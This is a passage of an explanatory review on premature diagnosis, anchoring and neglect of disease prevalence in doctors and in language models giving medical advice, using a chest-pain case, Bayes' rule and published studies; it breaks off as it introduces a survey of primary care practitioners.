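# Premature diagnosis and neglect of disease prevalence in medical advice from language models

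## How a diagnosis is reached and three ways it goes wrong

A doctor diagnoses prematurely when she settles on an explanation before the evidence supports it. She neglects prevalence when she calls a disease likely because the symptoms fit, without considering how common it is among similar patients. Researchers have studied both errors in doctors for decades. They now look for them in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, because so many people ask chatbots about their symptoms.

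*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey which found that 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one health purpose, with 25% using them to work out what is causing symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. According to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), one in four of ChatGPT's 800 million regular users ask about health care in a given week. By July, the company put that number at more than 300 million people a week, according to IT之家's *OpenAI上线ChatGPT Health* (2026). *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study published in *Nature Health*, sorted over 500,000 health conversations and found that nearly one in five dealt with personal symptoms or conditions.

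### A patient with chest pain

Chest pain has many possible causes, and a doctor keeps track of them with a differential diagnosis, a list of the diseases that could explain a patient's findings, ideally with a probability for each. *Improving the performance of a triage scale for chest pain patients* provides such a list, drawn from the diagnoses of 505 emergency patients thirty days after their visits. Of these patients, 16.8% had an acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or unstable angina), in which the heart muscle suddenly gets too little blood. Another 11% had other heart problems. Pain from muscles and bones accounted for 24.8%, acid reflux for 3.8%, and pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, for 1.6%. One patient had an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery. The largest group, 38.6%, had "non-specific chest pain", meaning that nobody had found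 a particular cause.

How much attention a diagnosis on the list deserves depends on its danger as well as its probability. An aortic dissection can kill within hours, so a doctor keeps it in mind even when its probability is a fraction of one percent, though she might well disregard a harmless condition that was equally unlikely. *How to Approach Patients with Acute Chest Pain* lists two uncommon conditions, dissection and pulmonary embolism, alongside coronary disease among the causes that need prompt evaluation.

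A hypothetical 58-year-old man comes to the emergency department of the university hospital in Lund, Sweden, with chest pain. *Diagnostic values of chest pain history, ECG, troponin and clinical gestalt* (Mokhtari, Dryver and colleagues, 2015), the source of the numbers used for his case, followed 1,151 patients who came there with chest pain in 2009.

When he walks in, the staff know only his complaint. In the study, 146 of the 1,151 patients had an acute coronary syndrome, so his starting probability is about 13%. If he were under forty, it would be close to zero, since none of the 177 patients that age had the syndrome. If the other causes divide roughly as they did among the 505 patients above, muscle pain is more likely than a heart problem.

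The doctor asks about the pain, and the patient describes a pressure in the middle of his chest that has lasted forty minutes and runs into his left arm. Doctors regard this as typical of a heart attack, so heart attack moves up the list. Muscle pain moves down, because it tends to hurt on movement or when someone presses on the spot. Among the Lund patients whose history the doctors judged typical of an acute coronary syndrome, 38.5% turned out to have one. A tearing pain through to the back would have raised dissection, and a swollen calf after a long flight would have raised the clot.

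Then come the tests. An electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, shows none of the changes that go with a heart muscle short of blood. A blood test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, comes back normal. It is tempting to strike the heart off the list at this point. But 59% of the Lund patients who did have an acute coronary syndrome had an ECG just as clean, and 58% had a first troponin below the hospital's cut-off, in part because troponin takes hours to rise. The man's probability falls to about 22%, still higher than when he came through the door. So the doctor keeps him and repeats the blood test. (Hospitals now have more sensitive troponin tests than Lund had in 2009, and a normal result on one of those would bring the figure down further.)

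### Bayes' rule

The 22% comes from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. At the bedside it is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. A probability of 20% is 0.2 divided by 0.8, or odds of 0.25, or one to four. *Bayes at the Bedside*, which applies the rule to a blood marker for multiple sclerosis, gives it in this form:

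post-test odds = pretest odds × likelihood ratio

The pretest probability is the probability of the disease before a test result or other finding, and the post-test probability is the probability afterwards. Before anyone has taken a history or examined the patient, the pretest probability is about the same as the prevalence, the share of people in the relevant group who have the disease. *Likelihood ratios* uses glaucoma as an example. About 2.5% of south Indians over forty have the common form of glaucoma, so a patient over forty who walks into a general eye clinic in south India has about a 2.5% chance of having it before the doctor asks any questions.

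The likelihood ratio measures how much a finding should change the odds of a disease. It is the probability of the finding in people with the disease divided by its probability in people without it. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. For a test with a yes-or-no result, the ratio can be calculated from sensitivity, the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity, the share of people without the disease who test negative. The likelihood ratio is sensitivity / (1 − specificity) for a positive result and (1 − sensitivity) / specificity for a negative result.

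Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity and 91% specificity. A positive result is ten times as probable in a person with the disease (90%) as in a person without it (9%), so the likelihood ratio is 10. This is strong evidence, but the patient's probability of having the disease after a positive result still depends on the probability before the test.

If the disease has a probability of 1%, the pretest odds are 1 to 99. A positive test multiplies those odds by ten, to 10 to 99, which is a probability of about 9%. Counting people gives the same result. Of 1,000 people like this, 10 have the disease, and 9 of them test positive. Of the 990 who don't have it, 9% also test positive, which is about 89 people. So only 9 of the 98 people who test positive have the disease.

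The man in Lund now has a probability of roughly 20%, so his pretest odds are 0.25. A positive result multiplies those odds by ten, to 2.5, which is a probability of about 71%. After the same positive result, then, one person is probably well and the other is probably ill. A negative result, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.11, would lower the man's probability from 20% to under 3%.

The rule also recovers the figures for his first hour. His starting odds were 146 to 1,005, or 0.145. Mokhtari and colleagues give a typical history a likelihood ratio of 4.3, and multiplying the two gives odds of 0.62, a probability of 38%, which agrees with what they counted. For the next step they found a typical history together with a clean ECG and a normal first troponin in 32% of the patients with an acute coronary syndrome and in 17% of the rest. That is a ratio of 1.9, and it turns the starting 13%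 into 22%. (The paper presents the 1.9 as the weight of the history alone once both tests are clean. But its percentages for the three kinds of history add up to 38%, and they would have to add up to 100% if the sum took in only patients with clean tests. The ratio must belong to the whole combination.)

A doctor without that count could have multiplied the separate ratios (4.3 for the history, 0.6 for the clean ECG and 0.7 for the normal troponin) and got 1.8, which is almost the same. This shortcut works only when the findings are independent, both among people with the disease and among people without it. Large heart attacks tend to produce both ECG changes and a high troponin, so multiplying the ratios for those findings (7.6 and 24.9) would count much of the same evidence twice. Programs built to do this arithmetic face the same problem.

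### Three separate faults

Base-rate neglect means giving too little weight to a disease's prevalence, or base rate, when judging from the findings how likely the disease is. Of the Lund patients with an acute coronary syndrome, 86% had a typical history. A doctor who remembers that figure may feel about 86% sure of the diagnosis when she hears the man describe his pain. But she needs the share of patients with a typical history who had the syndrome, which was 38.5%. That share is lower because many people in the emergency department did not have the syndrome, and a fifth of them also had a typical history.

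The right base rate also depends on where the patient is. In *Prevalence, Clinical Characteristics, and Angiographic Patterns Associated with Acute Coronary Syndrome*, 65.7% of 166 patients at the chest pain unit of a cardiac institute in Dar es Salaam had an acute coronary syndrome, and 10.8% had a pulmonary embolism. If the man went there with the same history and the likelihood ratio were still 4.3, his probability after the first conversation would be 89% instead of 38%. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because patients at a specialist unit have often been sent there because of their histories, so a typical history distinguishes less sharply between those who have the syndrome and those who don't. Even so, a doctor in Tanzania who used the Swedish numbers would badly underestimate his risk. Amoretti and Lalumera (2026) point out in *Clarifying the muddle* that neglecting the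 base rate can make an estimate too low as well as too high.

Anchoring means giving too much weight to early information, or to a suggested diagnosis, when later evidence arrives. Suppose the man says on arrival that he moved furniture yesterday and has probably pulled a muscle, and the doctor accepts this explanation. Some hours later, the probability that he has the disease being tested for is 20%, and a test with a likelihood ratio of 10 comes back positive. The probability should now be 71%. The doctor, still thinking of the furniture, raises the estimate only to perhaps 35%, as though the ratio had been about 2. *Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning* describes anchoring in these terms, as a post-test estimate that stays too close to its starting value. It adds that the anchor can be irrelevant. For example, doctors send some patients home from the low-priority part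 of an emergency department whom they would have admitted from the high-priority part.

Premature closure means settling on a diagnosis or plan before the evidence supports it, and no longer considering alternatives. Suppose a doctor correctly puts the man's chance of a dangerous disease at 13% to start, 38% after the history and 22% after the two normal tests. She then writes "muscle strain" in the record and sends him home without a second troponin test. She has used the base rate and weighed every result correctly, but she stopped while the chance of a dangerous disease was still above one in five and a cheap test could have resolved most of the remaining doubt.

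She may still turn out to be right. Four in five men in his position do not have an acute coronary syndrome, and if he had only pulled a muscle, a study that scores only final answers would mark her correct even though her closure was premature. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of premature closure, in doctors or in models. A researcher has to look at what evidence the doctor or model had when it settled on a diagnosis, and at how it treated the alternatives afterwards.

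Specialists disagree about whether premature closure is a bias. *Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning* lists it with anchoring, among the biases that lead doctors to depart from Bayes' rule when updating their estimates. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, deny that it is a bias. They define it as the early acceptance of one hypothesis followed by curtailed consideration of others, and attribute it to too much confidence in misleading early information. Neither account quite covers the doctor who sent the man home. No early clue misled her, and she had no further result to update on because she didn't order one. Bayes' rule determines how far a result should move an estimate, but not when to stop collecting results. That depends on thresholds for action, which a doctor has to set separately by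 weighing the cost of another test against the harm a mistake would do.

In practice these errors overlap. *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors* explains the link between anchoring and premature closure: a doctor moves past a wrong first idea by seeking more evidence for and against it, and premature closure ends that search early. But either error can occur without the other. For example, an anchored doctor can keep ordering tests but discount every result.

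Committing quickly to a diagnosis is not always premature. In Lund, when an ambulance ECG shows a heart attack with a raised ST segment (one stretch of the tracing), the patient usually skips the emergency department and goes straight to have his arteries imaged. Amoretti and Lalumera use a similar rule, under which patients with such an ECG go directly to coronary care, to argue that mental shortcuts that textbooks call biases can be reliable in the right setting. Their point is fair, though it concerns action more than belief. Among the patients with this ECG change who did reach the emergency department in Lund, about 70% had an acute coronary syndrome. That is far from certainty, but it is enough to act on when delay destroys heart muscle. Doctors can start treatment while they continue to consider other diagnoses.

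### How a language model produces an answer

A language model can write a diagnosis without doing any of this arithmetic. It computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in the text. The software picks one, usually from among the more probable, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. In-Mind's *Benefits and risks of asking AI for health advice* describes the result as fluent and often remarkably coherent text that draws on patterns learned from books, articles and websites. Many recent models write a long stretch of working before the reply that the user sees, and they produce that working in the same way.

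These are probabilities of words. Suppose the man stays at home, types that he has had a pressure in his chest since breakfast and moved furniture yesterday, and asks what it is. After writing "This is most likely a", the model might give the token "muscle" a probability of 60%. That number depends partly on how common muscle strain is, because the medical writing in the training data reflects it. It also depends on how the man phrased his message, how often people write about strains and heart attacks online, and what sort of reply the developers rewarded in later training. It is not the probability that he has strained a muscle, and the model can produce a fluent, confident sentence without computing that probability.

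A model can often state what share of emergency chest pain comes from the heart, and it can write out Bayes' rule and apply it correctly when asked. But it can also write a confident diagnosis without using this information, and the reader can't tell from the prose. If the model adds that it is "80% sure", that figure is also generated text, and researchers have to measure whether such figures match how often the model is right.

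The order in which a model writes its reply may also matter. Each token depends on the ones before it, so once the model has written "muscle strain", it is likely to go on to explain the strain and recommend rest. This is one plausible route to premature closure. Writing out reasoning that lists several causes before choosing one might prevent it, but the written reasoning might also start from an early guess and only justify it. Experiments are needed to tell which happens, because the mechanism is compatible with both.

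### Why a chat is not an exam

Much of the early evidence that language models are good at medicine came from examination questions. A typical question is a vignette, a paragraph giving the patient's age, history, examination and test results, and it asks for the single best answer. The question writer has already done a good part of the diagnostic work by choosing which facts to include, making sure they suffice, and guaranteeing that an answer exists. In the triage study, 38.6% of the chest pain patients still had no such answer after a month.

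A vignette also supplies all the facts at once, which hides some of these errors. Anchoring can be seen when new evidence arrives after a first impression, and premature closure when someone could have looked further and didn't. The study of simulated critically ill patients argues that doctors normally receive facts in sequence, so case notes or computer tasks that present everything in advance are a weaker way to study such errors.

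In a chat the facts come from the patient, who doesn't know which of them matter. The man at home may not think to mention his left arm, and he has no ECG or troponin result. The person typing may not be the patient. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that one in seven conversations about symptoms or conditions was on behalf of someone else, such as a child or an ageing parent. Such questions become more frequent in the evening and at night, when doctors are hardest to reach.

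The starting probability is also harder to estimate. The 13% in Lund applies to people who felt ill enough to go to an emergency department. People who type a question at home presumably have milder complaints on average, and they live in many countries. Only about 22% of the Copilot conversations came from the United States. Without the man's age, his country or his reason for writing, a model has no good way to choose between the base rate in Lund, the one in Dar es Salaam and a rate far below both.

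A doctor would ask follow-up questions, but a chatbot can do so only if the conversation lasts beyond one exchange. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) examined chat logs from 956 visits by patients with access to a chatbot and found that 81.5% of the conversations consisted of a single message and a single reply.

The chatbot may partly cause this brevity. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes an experiment in which dermatologists secretly posed as a chatbot. The people who wrote to them sent more messages and answered more questions than people who wrote to a language model.

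## What studies of doctors found about these errors

Researchers usually study premature closure in doctors by looking back at cases where the diagnosis went wrong. They usually study base-rate neglect by giving doctors a short written problem with one right answer. People who test language models have adopted both methods, along with their weaknesses.

### Working backwards from mistakes

In *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005), Mark Graber and colleagues examined 100 diagnostic errors by specialists in internal medicine. They found the cases through hospital quality checks, voluntary reports and autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis. Then they read the records and, where they could, interviewed the doctors. Ninety cases involved injury, and 33 patients died.

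Few of the errors had a single cause. Nobody was at fault in seven cases, and the team counted 548 contributing factors in the other 93, nearly six per case. Faults in the system, such as poor communication or inefficient procedures, contributed to 65% of the errors, and faults in the doctor's thinking contributed to 74%. Premature closure was the most common cause, while lack of knowledge was an uncommon one.

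In a more recent Swiss study, *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, two clinicians read the records of 347 patients in random order, rather than starting from known mistakes, and found a diagnostic error in 52 (15%). In 40 of the 52, the treating doctors had failed to consider the correct diagnosis, and in 31 they had failed to order appropriate tests.

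That may be premature closure on a large scale, or the doctors may have missed the disease because they never learned that it can look like this. Both studies looked for causes only among the errors, so neither shows how often doctors stop considering other diagnoses just as early and turn out to be right.

### A positive test for a rare disease

The classic evidence on base rates comes from a question that Casscells and colleagues asked doctors in 1978, reproduced in Johnson and Tubau's *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (2015). A disease has a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, and its test has a false positive rate of 5%. What is the chance that a person who tests positive has the disease, if you know nothing about their symptoms?

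Among 1,000 people, one has the disease and about 50 of the others test positive anyway. If the test never misses a case, which readers of the question have to assume, the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease is 1 in 51, or about 2%. Only 18% of the doctors gave that answer. Another 45% answered 95%, which comes from subtracting the 5% false positive rate from 100% and ignoring the prevalence. Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math* reports that 14 of 61 doctors, hospital staff and medical students answered correctly in a 2014 repeat.

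David Eddy set doctors a similar problem about breast cancer screening. According to *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues, 2015), 1% of the women in the problem have cancer, and a mammogram is positive for 80% of those with cancer and 9.6% of those without. A woman with a positive mammogram therefore has a 7.8% chance of cancer. Eddy reported that 95 of 100 doctors estimated it at between 70% and 80%. He thought they had mistaken the chance that a woman with cancer tests positive for the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer. The doctor in Lund risked the same mistake with her patient's typical history.

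In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer calls Eddy's study informal. Doctors' estimates in Gigerenzer's own experiments ranged from 1% to 90%, which suggests that the doctors weren't all making the same mistake. Johnson and Tubau also doubt that base-rate neglect explains the failures in general, because the typical error changes with the wording of the question and some people answer with the base rate alone.

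Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage argued that much of the difficulty came from stating such problems in percentages. They restated them in natural frequencies, which are counts of people from a single group. Of 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer, and 8 of these get a positive mammogram. Of the 990 without cancer, 95 also get one. So 8 of the 103 women with a positive mammogram have cancer, which is the same 7.8%.

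The counts make the problem easier because part of the calculation is already done. The 80% and the 9.6% are shares of two groups of very different sizes, so the reader has to multiply each by the size of its group before comparing them. The 8 and the 95 are the results of that multiplication, so the reader only has to add them and divide 8 by the total. Other psychologists think the counts help mainly by letting people picture the women with cancer as a small part of all those who test positive.

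Stating a problem in natural frequencies instead of percentages can help doctors a lot. Hoffrage and colleagues describe a colon cancer problem that 1 of 24 doctors solved, or nearly solved, with percentages, while 16 of another 24 solved it with natural frequencies. Among 160 gynaecologists, the share of right answers rose from 21% to 87%, though *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* makes clear that this followed training in how to translate percentages into counts. A version of the Casscells question in counts got 72% right answers, but it also states that the test never misses a case, so the change of format can't explain the whole improvement. The average effect is more modest. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* cites a meta-analysis of 35 studies in which only about 24% of people solved such problems with natural frequencies, compared with 4% with probabilities.

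Doctors still make these errors. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave 30 doctors and 56 students eight problems stated in percentages and asked how certain they were of each answer. Depending on the problem, between 65% and 93% of participants were wrong. On a scale from −4 (always wrong and very certain) to +4 (always right and very certain), the doctors averaged −0.55 and the students −0.83, a difference that could be due to chance. Specialists and senior doctors averaged −0.15, which was better than the −1.24 average for residents, who are still in specialist training. Those two averages are rough because one group had 19 doctors and the other had 11.

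It is unclear how far these findings apply to doctors' judgments about real patients. Doctors in these studies were given the prevalence and tested on whether they could combine it with the other numbers. With a real patient, a doctor has to supply the prevalence herself, but she may also have learned from years of screening results that most positives are false, without ever calculating the proportion. Hoffrage and colleagues point out that people and animals come close to Bayes' rule when they learn probabilities by observing events over time.

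### Biased thinking or missing knowledge

Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician, is the best-known advocate of the view that diagnostic errors come mainly from biases of fast thinking. Psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking, which recognises a pattern, from slow, deliberate thinking, which works through the evidence. Ely, Graber and Croskerry argue that doctors work mostly in the fast mode, and that familiar situations make them comfortable and overconfident. In *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure* (2021), Croskerry and Campbell analysed thirty real emergency cases in depth to look for biases and other causes of error. They preferred real cases because experiments seem to disturb the setting in which doctors make diagnoses.

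Geoffrey Norman, a researcher in medical education, and his colleagues think that missing knowledge explains more of the errors than biases do. They also distrust the method of looking for biases in old cases. *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues, 2017), which Norman co-wrote, reports an experiment on that method. Each of 37 doctors read eight accounts of how a colleague had worked up a case and ticked the biases they saw on a list. The outcome implied that the colleague had been right in half the cases and wrong in the other half. The doctors found an average of 1.75 biases when the colleague seemed to have been right and 3.45 when the colleague seemed to have been wrong. They did not agree on which biases were present, with agreement scores between 0.000 and 0.044.

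This is a serious problem for Graber's figures and Croskerry's thirty cases, because the investigators in both knew that the diagnosis had failed. Such reviews are a poor way to count biases, though the biases may still have been present.

The two views also differ on whether hurry and distraction should cause more errors. They should if slow thinking normally catches the errors of fast thinking. But experiments comparing doctors told to be thorough with doctors told to go as fast as they could found no difference in accuracy, although severe time pressure made novices less accurate. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* reports three experiments in which interruptions had no demonstrable effect either.

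The most informative experiment tested both explanations at once. In *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020) tried to induce availability bias, the tendency to judge a diagnosis likely because it comes easily to mind, in 62 Dutch medical residents. The residents first saw cases from one of two sets of diseases, assigned at random. One set included inflammatory bowel disease. They then diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled the diseases they had just seen but had a different diagnosis, such as coeliac disease. Finally, they had to decide quickly which findings belonged to which disease, and the researchers scored them on the findings that distinguish diseases that look alike.

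On the four cases meant to mislead them, residents with less of this knowledge wrongly named a disease from the first round 0.97 times on average, compared with 0.35 times for those with more. Without the earlier exposure, the averages were 0.61 and 0.52, so the bias seems to have affected only the less knowledgeable group. Even in that group, the rise from 0.61 to 0.97 narrowly missed statistical significance. Both groups spent about the same time on each case, so the difference came from what they knew rather than from slower thinking.

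The experiment did not assign knowledge at random, so the better-informed residents may have differed in other ways too. Still, it suggests that the dispute rests partly on a false choice. A recent case can make any doctor think of the wrong disease, and she needs to know what would rule it out before she can reject it. *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology* raises the possibility that poor diagnostic skill, for instance in reading scans, also causes premature closure. A doctor who misreads a scan as confirming her first idea sees no reason to keep looking.

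### Attempts to correct the errors

If fast thinking causes these errors, interrupting it should help. Ely and colleagues proposed a general checklist that makes doctors stop and reflect, and a specific one that lists the dangerous diagnoses they must not miss. Their argument rests on theory. The specific checklist would help whether the errors come from fast thinking or gaps in knowledge, because it also reminds doctors of diseases they may have forgotten.

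Results for reflection are mixed. Mamede and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which going back over a first diagnosis tended to counteract availability bias. But *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias* describes a study of dengue fever cases by Li and colleagues, in which reflection did not always correct the misdiagnoses. Mamede's own results suggest that more thought helps a doctor who knows which findings to look for, which may explain the difference.

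Courses about bias have had some success with students. In a study by Chew and colleagues, which *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* summarises, final-year students who had learned about biases did better than a comparison group on five cases. However, the researchers had built those cases around common biases, and the trial was not fully randomised. Ginsburg (2025), in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, calls the research mixed but tending to show a benefit. Norman and those who agree with him argue that teaching doctors to recognise biases does not reduce their errors, but that helping them reorganise their medical knowledge brings small but consistent gains. The sceptics have the stronger argument for now, because success on cases written to contain a bias is weak evidence that the training works on a ward, where cases are not designed that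 way.

### Do the labels fit language models?

Researchers already describe models in these terms. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* justifies this by arguing that models lack true cognition but can behave in ways that mirror human tendencies. That resemblance is enough to justify using the terms to describe a model's answer, but not to explain why the model gave it.

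In *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes*, Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 193 questions from a British exam for hospital doctors. They ran the full set three times in the model's quick "Instant" mode and three times in its "Thinking" mode, which uses more computation to reason before answering. Instant got 94.8% right and Thinking 97.2%. Two reviewers, who did not know which mode had produced which answer, then sorted the 46 wrong answers by type of error.

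The largest group, 12 answers, contradicted or misread the question. The team classed another 11 as availability bias, which it defined broadly enough to include neglect of base rates, one as anchoring, and three as premature closure. All three premature closures were Instant mode's answers to the same question, so they are weak evidence that faster thinking causes this error.

The reviewers agreed with each other far more than Zwaan's doctors did, scoring 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement. They had definitions with worked examples and had to choose one main error per answer. They also often saw the model miss the same question several times, which makes agreement easier. Hindsight could still have biased them, because they knew every answer was wrong and compared each explanation with the official one to find the error. Nobody checked the model's correct answers for the same errors.

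Some of the labels also assume a cause. The study's definition of availability bias refers to diagnoses that are familiar or "likely over-represented in the LLM training data", but the reviewers couldn't see the training data. In the study's example, a model suggests breast cancer to a young woman whose lump is far more likely to be harmless. Diyasena and colleagues accept that the outputs can't establish a mechanism, and that the explanation a model gives may not reflect how it reached its answer.

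An experiment like Mamede's could show more, because it creates the conditions for an error and then measures whether the error follows. This is easier with a model than with doctors, because a researcher can run the same case hundreds of times in fresh conversations and change one sentence. One such case could be the man with chest pain who moved furniture yesterday. If the model names muscle strain more often when the furniture is mentioned in the first line than in the last, with every other fact the same, then the order of the facts is affecting the diagnosis.

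That would establish something like anchoring in the output. To find the cause, the researcher would have to vary the possible causes separately. She could add to the prompt the findings that distinguish a strain from a heart attack. If the error disappears, the model probably lacked that knowledge or did not use it without help. If the error persists, she could make the model list several causes before it names one, to test whether naming a diagnosis early influences the rest of the text. For availability bias, she could train copies of a small model on texts that mention a rare disease more or less often, and compare how often they diagnose it. A doctor may overrate a disease because she saw a case yesterday, but a model in a new conversation, with no memory of earlier ones, has no recent case to influence it, so the same wrong answer would need another explanation.

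Researchers can test a language model for base-rate neglect by giving it problems like Eddy's, stated once in percentages and once in natural frequencies. The problems need new numbers, because the famous ones and their answers are probably in the model's training data. If the model fails with percentages but succeeds with natural frequencies, it has much the same difficulty as the doctors. Some models may solve both versions and still suggest a rare disease to a patient whose symptoms have a common cause. The training that helped the gynaecologists would not help these models, because they can already do the arithmetic but don't apply it when giving advice.

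## Whether models allow for how common a disease is

Even a model that applies Bayes' rule correctly needs a starting probability for each disease. A chatbot normally has no table of prevalences, so it has to get the number from its training or from the conversation.

Some of the training text states how common diseases are, and a model can often repeat those figures. The text also mentions some diseases far more often than others, and a model tends to name those more readily, whether or not they are common. Later training can shift this balance, for instance if developers reward answers that warn about dangerous diseases. A user, or a hospital that sets up a chatbot for its patients, can also write the prevalence into the prompt.

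How often people write about a disease is a poor guide to how many people have it, because doctors publish case reports about patients who surprised them and rarely about ordinary pulled muscles. Even if texts mentioned every disease in proportion to its prevalence, they would give only an average across all people, and a doctor needs the figure for her patient's group. Among people with chest pain, for example, the share with an acute coronary syndrome ranged from zero in the Lund patients under forty to 66% in Dar es Salaam.

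*Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) measures how strongly text associates particular diseases with race and gender, and compares the result with GPT-4's outputs and with actual prevalence in the United States. Developers rarely disclose what they trained a model on, so this kind of study usually relies on public datasets that resemble the training text.

### Diagnosis by counting words

A few models have public training text. In *Counting Clues*, Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025) used such text to test how well text frequency alone can answer diagnosis questions. Their program, which they call a ranker, answers multiple-choice questions by counting words.

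For each question, GPT-4o first picks out five clinical findings from the description of the patient, without seeing the possible answers. The ranker then looks up two kinds of count in the training text: how often each candidate diagnosis occurs, and how often it occurs within 1,000 tokens of each finding. It puts these counts into Bayes' rule as if they were counts of patients. The diagnosis's share of the text stands in for its prevalence. The share of its mentions that have the finding nearby stands in for the probability of the finding in people with the disease. If C(d) is the count for diagnosis d, and C(d, x) is the count for d together with finding x, the score for k findings comes out as

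score(d) = C(d, x₁) × C(d, x₂) × … × C(d, xₖ) / C(d)^(k−1)

The ranker chooses the diagnosis with the highest score. In practice, it adds 0.001 to every count so that a single zero doesn't eliminate a diagnosis, and it works with logarithms. Multiplying the counts assumes that findings are independent within each disease, which is often untrue.

For his case, suppose the text mentions "heart attack" a million times, 40,000 of them near "chest pressure" and 20,000 near "left arm pain". It mentions "muscle strain" 200,000 times, 1,000 of them near each finding. Heart attack scores 40,000 × 20,000 / 1,000,000, or 800, and muscle strain scores 1,000 × 1,000 / 200,000, or 5. This ranking is sensible, but the calculation treats heart attacks as five times as common as strains because the text mentions them five times as often. In the triage study, about three patients had pain from muscles or bones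 for every two with an acute coronary syndrome.

Jia and colleagues tested the ranker on 719 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, each with five possible answers, so guessing would get 20% right. With the text used to train a small open model called OLMo, the ranker got 46.7% right and OLMo itself got 44.1%. With a public reconstruction of the training text for LLaMA 65B, an older and larger model, the ranker got 44.5% and LLaMA 65B got 47.0%. Using GPT-4o to pick out the findings made little difference, since the ranker still got 44.0% with OLMo's text when a weaker model picked them out.

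A program with no medical knowledge beyond word counts can earn about as many marks as these models, which is a good reason to distrust exam marks as evidence of clinical reasoning, at least when the marks are this low. The similar marks don't show that the models also work by counting. If OLMo did what the ranker does, the two should get the same questions right, but both were right on only 24.8% of the questions, compared with 20.6% expected for two unrelated methods with those marks. Much stronger models now correctly answer more than nine in ten questions on comparable exams, far more than the ranker does.

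The exam is also a poor test of whether the counts resemble prevalence, because an exam writer can choose a rare disease as the answer as easily as a common one. A candidate can therefore do well without knowing how common each disease is. In one question, the ranker correctly picked myasthenia gravis, a rare disease of nerves and muscles, for a woman with double vision and a drooping eyelid.

### Three ways to get a probability out of a model

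Testing a model's starting probability means extracting a number from the model and comparing it with what happened to real patients. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of doing this with two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B. They used the records of 660 patients at a large American hospital. Doctors had reviewed the charts and found sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection) in 43% of the patients, an irregular heartbeat in 16% and heart failure in 11%. The researchers wrote each patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results as a long sentence and gave it to the model.

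The simplest method was to ask the model how likely the patient was to have the disease and take the percentage it wrote. Another was to ask whether the patient had the disease, with "A" for yes and "B" for no, and take the probability the model gave to each letter as the next token, rescaling the two to add up to 100%. For the last method, the team trained an ordinary statistical classifier to predict the disease from the numbers the model computes internally while reading the sentence. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier directly on the patients' measurements.

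A useful probability should at least be higher for patients who have the disease than for those who don't. Gao and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen patient with the disease got a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 50%. The percentages the models wrote scored 50.9% on average, and the next-token probabilities scored 49.9%.

The next-token probabilities stayed between 32.3% and 33.7% for every patient and disease. This was fairly close to the actual rate of sepsis, 43%, so the average gap between predicted and observed rates for sepsis was only 7 percentage points, slightly better than the 9 points of the classifier trained on the measurements. For heart failure, which 11% of the patients had, the gap grew to between 21 and 25 points. These probabilities cannot serve as pretest probabilities, because they were almost the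 same for both diseases even though heart failure was about four times rarer.

This method's failure makes sense because the probability of the letter "A" is a prediction about text, which can depend on how often "A" is the answer to questions in this format and on how later training shaped the model's replies to yes-or-no questions. The written percentages did no better, and small changes to the prompt changed them a lot. Llama3's percentages for heart failure were off by an average of 77 points, which is possible only if it gave high figures to most of the patients. When the description also mentioned the patient's sex, the average error fell to 1 point.

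Only the classifier trained on the models' internal numbers worked, and for sepsis it did nearly as well as the one trained on the raw measurements. So the models took in useful information about the patients but did not turn it into a usable percentage. The classifier had learned from hundreds of patients with known diagnoses, which taught it how common each disease was in that hospital. Neither model had that advantage, and both are old and weak by current standards. A doctor given only a list of laboratory values might also struggle with the task.

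### 553 practitioners and two models

A better-known experiment allows a direct comparison between doctors and models. It began as a survey of 553 American primary care practitioners, nearly nine in ten of them doctors, between June 2018 and November 2019 (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021, *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*). The practitioners estimated the probability of a disease in four short cases before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. An expert panel worked out the reference answers from published research.

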